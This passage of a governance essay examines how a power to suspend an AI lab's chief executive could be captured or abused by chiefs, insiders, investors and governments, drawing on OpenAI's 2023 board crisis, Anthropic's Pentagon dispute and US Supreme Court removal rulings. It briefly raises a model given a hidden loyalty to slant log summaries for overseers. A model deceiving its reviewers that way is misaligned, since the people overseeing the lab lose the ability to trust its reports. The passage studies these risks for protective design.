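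For that reason, a lapsed suspension should return the chief to office without necessarily restoring all of the chief's access. The chief could run the business again while two other people still had to approve any copying or retraining of the model under examination. A suspension for incapacity needs a different rule, because the chief might still be unconscious when it would otherwise lapse on day 21. It could continue as long as two independent doctors renewed their finding every month, and the chief could ask for a new medical examination at any time.

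## How could the power be captured or abused?

How a rule for suspending a chief executive is used depends on the motives of the people who apply it. Capture means that the chief executive or another interested party controls the removing body. Abuse means using the power for something other than its intended purpose, such as winning a contract or a promotion. Either can lead to an unjustified removal, and a captured body can also refuse to act against a dangerous chief executive. The parties with the most to gain from capture or abuse are the chief executive, ambitious insiders, investors and suppliers, and governments.

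### The chief

A chief executive can control the body that can remove them without bribing anyone, by influencing who joins it. Ilya Sutskever thought OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman only after several directors had left, because the majority had been friendly with Altman. Even a loyal minority can protect a chief executive. In the five-judge example, two loyal judges were enough to let about half of dangerous chiefs survive the vote.

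Members who start out sceptical may soften, because they get most of their information from the chief and may need the chief's goodwill to be reappointed. Part-time members will probably use an AI model to read thousands of pages of logs. If they use the lab's own model, the chief could slant its summary by giving it a hidden loyalty. A rival lab's model would be safer, provided the members also check some of the logs themselves.

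A removal blocked in this way would look uneventful from outside. The body would receive a complaint, ask the chief executive about it, accept the answer and close the file. An unjustified removal is less likely, since chief executives will not suspend themselves. But a founder who had become board chair could ask old allies on the removing body to suspend a successor who was investigating the founder's past use of the models.

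### Ambitious insiders

A deputy or head of security who controls the evidence can mislead the removing body even if its members are all honest. The insider could forge a log entry, leave out the message that explains an order, or wait to accuse the chief executive until the chief executive is ill. In the worst case, the deputy supplies the evidence for removal, becomes interim chief executive, and then helps the inquiry find more evidence.

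Before OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, Mira Murati supplied most of the screenshots, and she then became interim chief executive. She probably wasn't trying to replace him, since she pressed for his return, but another deputy in her position might have wanted the job.

Insiders can also block a removal that should happen. An inquiry would expose executives who helped the chief executive get around a safeguard, so they have a reason to stay silent. Someone with proof of misconduct may prefer to trade it for a promotion, since they can't use it as a threat once the chief executive has gone.

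### Investors and suppliers

Investors can pressure the body that has the power to remove a chief executive through their votes, their contracts or threats to withhold money. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust that chooses most of the directors. A cloud company that owns stock in a lab can threaten to withhold computing power as well as funding.

Anthropic's investors became involved in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, when the government threatened to stop military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, discussed the matter with Amazon's chief, Andy Jassy, and some investors called their contacts in the administration, according to *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026). Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person told Reuters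 it was "an ego and diplomacy problem". *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company's biggest backers were staying silent in public.

Anthropic's investors did not all agree about its standoff with the Pentagon. For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) spoke to six people who had invested in the company. One disagreed with Amodei's position, while another thought he had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Mathews notes that the largest investors would have more influence than the roughly 270 others.

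Neither she nor Reuters mentions anyone trying to replace Amodei. Some investors thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. But if investors had controlled a removal trigger, those who saw his ego as the problem would have had an obvious way to remove him. Suspending a chief for refusing a lucrative contract would be unjustified. Investors could also block a justified removal by protecting a chief whose misuse of a model was making them rich.

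### Governments

A government can appoint the removing body or pressure one that it does not appoint. It can also demand a chief executive's resignation without the legal power to enforce the demand. On August 7, 2025, President Trump wrote that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". He gave no evidence, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025). Some lawmakers had raised security concerns about investments Tan had made in Chinese companies as a venture capitalist.

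Tan professed his allegiance to the United States in a letter to employees and visited Trump at the White House. On August 22 Trump announced that the government was taking a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, and called Tan "highly respected" (Price and Liedtke, 2025, *Trump's Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*). Intel said the government would pay $8.9 billion for the shares, using money it had already awarded to the company. The shares were worth $1.9 billion more than that at the day's market price. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

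Trump's demand that Tan resign may not have caused Intel to sell the government a stake. Intel had lost more than $22 billion since the end of 2023, and the administration wanted something in return for subsidies to chipmakers. But the sale did nothing to reduce any security risk from Tan's investments, and if they posed none, Trump had no good reason to demand his resignation. A president with the legal power to suspend chief executives could make the same kind of demand and enforce it, or drop a justified case once the company had offered enough.

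The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic lasted longer and reached the courts. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Before the deadline, Pentagon officials publicly questioned Amodei's character, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported.

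Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the department's justification, a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the announcements. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formalized the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

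In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process beforehand, and broken the law on supply-chain risks. By then, the government's only remaining complaint specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and another court upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found no retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

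On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

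Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and an army has good reason to worry about a company that could secretly change the software it supplies. Secretly changing whom a model serves would be a proper ground for suspending a chief executive. But Amodei had stated his restrictions openly and written them into contracts. If officials could have suspended him for a loss of trust, they could have cited his open refusal as grounds, and the September ruling suggests that some judges would have deferred to them.

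Officials can also put indirect pressure on a private body that has the power to remove a chief executive. Trustees facing an order like the one in June 2026, which took two of Anthropic's models offline, might dismiss the chief executive just to get the order lifted. Officials might also warn trustees not to remove a chief executive who cooperates with them.

### Can an American regulator be independent of the president?

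Congress could try to prevent such abuse by giving the power to a regulator that the president does not control. The Supreme Court made that much harder on June 29, 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a precedent from 1935.

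The Court's majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officers who use it. In the Court's view, an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in the government's name. A regulator would have to do at least one of these things to suspend a lab's chief. The ruling formally covers only the trade commission, and the Court left open whether its reasoning extends to lower-ranking officials and specialist courts. Even so, a president could probably dismiss the leaders of a new AI commission at will, whatever its founding law said.

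In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court held that a president can dismiss a governor only for cause, after giving notice and a chance to answer, and that judges can keep a governor in office while she sues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on a tradition, dating back to the First Bank of the United States, of keeping monetary policy out of politics. AI regulation has no such tradition, so an AI regulator is unlikely to get the same protection.

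The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or serious enough to justify dismissal. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* reports that she called it a "manufactured pretext" to punish her for her decisions on interest rates. Her case shows a risk of relying on stated grounds for removal, because an official who wants to remove someone for a forbidden reason can look for a permitted one.

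Congress still has other ways to restrain a regulator. It could require Senate confirmation of the members, a quorum, or a supermajority vote that needs support from both parties. It could also make the regulator present its evidence to a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, and let the judge decide whether to order the suspension. These measures all make a politically motivated suspension harder, but they cannot make a regulator act against a chief executive whom the president wants to protect, because the president could dismiss any member who tried.

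These rulings concern federal officials. A company or trust can still give the members of its own removal body fixed terms and protect them from dismissal, so a private body could be more secure against a president than a federal agency. But it would still be exposed to pressure through the lab's contracts and products.

### What each safeguard fixes and what it worsens

| Safeguard | Threat it answers | Threat it worsens |
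|---|---|---|
| Several unconnected bodies each appoint a member | One party chooses the whole removing body | The chief needs only a few friendly members to block a removal |
| Long, staggered terms | A chief, investor or government replaces members quickly | A captured member stays for years |
| No financial stake in the lab | Investors and insiders profit from the vote | Members act carelessly because a ruined lab costs them nothing |
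| Removers cannot succeed the chief | An insider removes the chief to get the job | A dangerous chief stays because the best successor is barred |
| Written reasons before the vote | A government or investor invents reasons later | A leaked draft warns the chief |
| Published governing documents | The chief or investors hold a hidden veto | Outsiders learn which members to put pressure on |
| Outside review of bad-faith use | Any holder abuses the power | The chief frightens members with lawsuits |
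| No amendment without the removing body's consent | Founders or investors repeal the trigger | The removing body keeps its power for good |

Dividing appointments among independent appointers makes it harder for an interested party to force a suspension or removal, but it can make a removal easier to block. Suppose each appointer has a 20 percent chance of falling under the same party's control. If one appointer chooses all five members, the party has a 20 percent chance of controlling them all. If five independent appointers choose one member each, the party has a 5.8 percent chance of controlling the three votes needed for a suspension, and a 0.7 percent chance of controlling the four needed for a removal. But it has a 26 percent chance of controlling at least two members, which is enough to block a removal. Blocking a suspension takes three members, so the chance of that is again 5.8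 percent.

The benefit shrinks if the appointers are not independent of one another. A university, a research foundation and a cloud company may look unconnected but all depend on the same government for money.

Staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to pack the body. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026), so about one term ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a new appointer needs at least six years to choose a majority. But members who understood the AI models when they joined might not understand them 14 years later.

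Members who are barred from owning the lab's stock should also be barred from later working for the lab or its investors, because a member who hopes for such a job has something to gain from the vote. These bans cannot protect members from pressure on the company itself. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity in 2023, and they still gave way when the staff threatened to leave.

The bar on succession is also easy to evade if it covers only the people who vote. It should extend to whoever supplied the main evidence and to any company that employs a member. Otherwise a member could vote to remove the chief and then support a merger with their employer. The wider bar could rule out the most capable deputy, which is another reason to have a second candidate ready.

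Written reasons help most when members must sign and date them before they act. The Pentagon's memo came after the public announcements, and Lin used that timing as evidence against the government. A careful member who wants to abuse the power will write a pretext beforehand, so the reasons must also be relevant to the job. In Cook's case, the Supreme Court said that whether misconduct is cause for dismissal depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the job. A removing body could apply the same test, which would let it suspend a chief executive for lying to an auditor about a model but not for an old tax dispute.

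Publishing the rules lets outsiders find weaknesses, such as an easy way for stockholders to end a trust like Anthropic's. A lab can publish who holds each power and how to change it while keeping operational details secret, such as which security employee will close the chief executive's accounts.

Outside review will usually come too late to undo an abusive suspension. Lin ruled almost six months after Hegseth designated Anthropic, and a three-week suspension would have ended long before then. Review can still deter abuse if members found to have acted in bad faith lose their seats. Members should not be punished for honest mistakes, or they would be afraid to act on good but incomplete evidence. The two rulings on Anthropic also show how much the outcome can depend on the court and the law it applies, especially when the government cites national security.

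The last safeguard in the table, a removing body that nobody can dismiss and whose powers nobody can change without its consent, carries the greatest risk. Such a body is very hard to capture from outside, but it may itself become the unaccountable power that the trigger was meant to prevent. Its members could choose like-minded successors, ignore misconduct by their friends and threaten any chief executive they disliked.

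Members could be made removable for serious misconduct, but only by a court or another body that the chief does not control. The procedure in Cook's case is a useful model. It would give a member notice, a chance to answer, and the right to stay in office while a judge considers the matter, which would stop a chief from removing members just before a vote. But a corrupt member could still vote in the meantime, so a judge should be able to exclude a member from a particular case when there is strong evidence of a bribe or threat.

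Amendments need a similar compromise. The rules could let an outside court approve a change that the removing body opposes, after a delay of perhaps a year, so that investors could still correct a bad rule. A ban on changes while a case against the chief executive is under way, suggested earlier for Anthropic's trust, would suit any trigger.

### Does a trigger only move the danger?

Critics can object that a removal trigger only moves the danger of one person controlling a frontier lab to whoever can remove that person. The new holder of that power may be worse, because the public watches a committee of trustees less closely than a famous chief executive. A trustee who can end a chief executive's career can also control the lab without running it, for example by asking for a change to a model and expecting the chief executive to listen.

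The risk of capture is a good objection to a power to dismiss the chief executive and choose a successor, since whoever captured that power would gain control of the lab. A power only to suspend would be much less useful to a usurper. Suppose the holder can suspend the chief executive for three weeks but cannot give orders to staff, use the models or choose the interim chief. If a usurper captured the holder and used the power, someone else would run the lab for those three weeks, and there would be a written record of the reasons for the suspension and a review of whether they were honest. To gain control of the models, the usurper would also have to capture the interim chief or the body that chose that person.

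A power limited to temporary suspension can still be used for blackmail. A chief executive who is told to release a model or face suspension may comply if three weeks away would be worse than releasing it. A rival or a foreign government might want the suspension itself, for example to disrupt a lab just before a major launch. Several suspensions in a row would also amount to a removal.

Further rules would make threats to use the trigger less effective. The holder should have to put any communication with the chief about the lab's business in writing and copy it to the board. A member who asks for a favour in return for not using the trigger should lose their seat. A second suspension should require new evidence and the agreement of a different body. The lab can also weaken the threat by preparing to run well without its chief, because a chief who expects the company to survive a short absence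 has less reason to give in.

The objection also overlooks the danger of having no trigger. A chief executive whom nobody can remove already has the power that critics fear a committee might acquire, along with the staff, the computers and the models. Under a suspension-only rule, the chief still runs the lab, and the trigger's holder can suspend the chief but cannot take over. Someone could still capture both the chief and the holder, but would have to win over more people, any of whom might refuse or report the attempt.
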